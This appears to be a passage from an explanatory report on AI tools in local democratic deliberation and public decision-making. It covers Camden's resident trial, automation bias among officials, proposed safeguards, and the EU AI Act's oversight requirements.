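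There may be a good explanation. The council considered the ranking unreliable because of the problems with PSi, the later sessions covered feasibility, and residents could amend the final text. But the report to the cabinet also notes that the findings match the council's existing priorities, and claims a "wider democratic mandate" for them. Only the appendix shows that the residents' first choice had been something else.

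Approval by an official can become a formality. An official who has to review 200 recommendations a day, with no time to work out an alternative, will probably approve nearly all of them. She is still legally responsible, but the machine is in effect making the decisions. Governments could check for this by recording how often officials depart from the recommendations, and by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong one to see whether anyone rejects it.

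### Proposed safeguards

A right to add options would limit the power of whoever drafts the proposal. In the parks example, a single resident could defeat the official's plan by proposing £6 million. For a similar reason, Fish and colleagues want participants to vote on one another's statements as well as the machine's. With thousands of participants, though, somebody has to shorten the list, and whoever does so gains the same kind of power. One solution would be to put any option with a set number of supporters on the ballot automatically, so that neither staff nor a model could leave it out.

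Another safeguard is to link each clause of a group statement to the opinions behind it, as Zaghouani proposes. In Camden, this would have let readers trace an action from the first list to the final text or see where it disappeared.

The record of the cabinet's decision on adult social care shows why such links matter. The website opengovernment.network adds AI-generated summaries to council records, and its summary of this decision describes the approval of a housing redevelopment instead. A reader who had only the summary would have no reason to suspect the mistake. The site prints the official record below the summary and warns readers to check it, so anyone who does can see that the summary is wrong.

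In two workshops in July 2025, before the trial began, Camden residents supported testing new tools but asked the council to make sure the data were accurate, offer accessible support and be open about how it used the technology. The council now intends to look for tools that are open-source, customizable and tested with users where possible. Open-source code would let outsiders examine how a platform eliminates ideas or predicts votes, but they would also need the data to check a particular result.

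Other safeguards apply when AI makes the decisions. MIR Online notes that the EU's AI Act, which does not yet bind Albania, treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk and requires human oversight, transparency and an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights. Sætra's condition of control and backup is more demanding, because people can take back control only if they can still do the work. A procurement office that had dismissed its staff could switch off an AI system but would have nobody to award the contracts.
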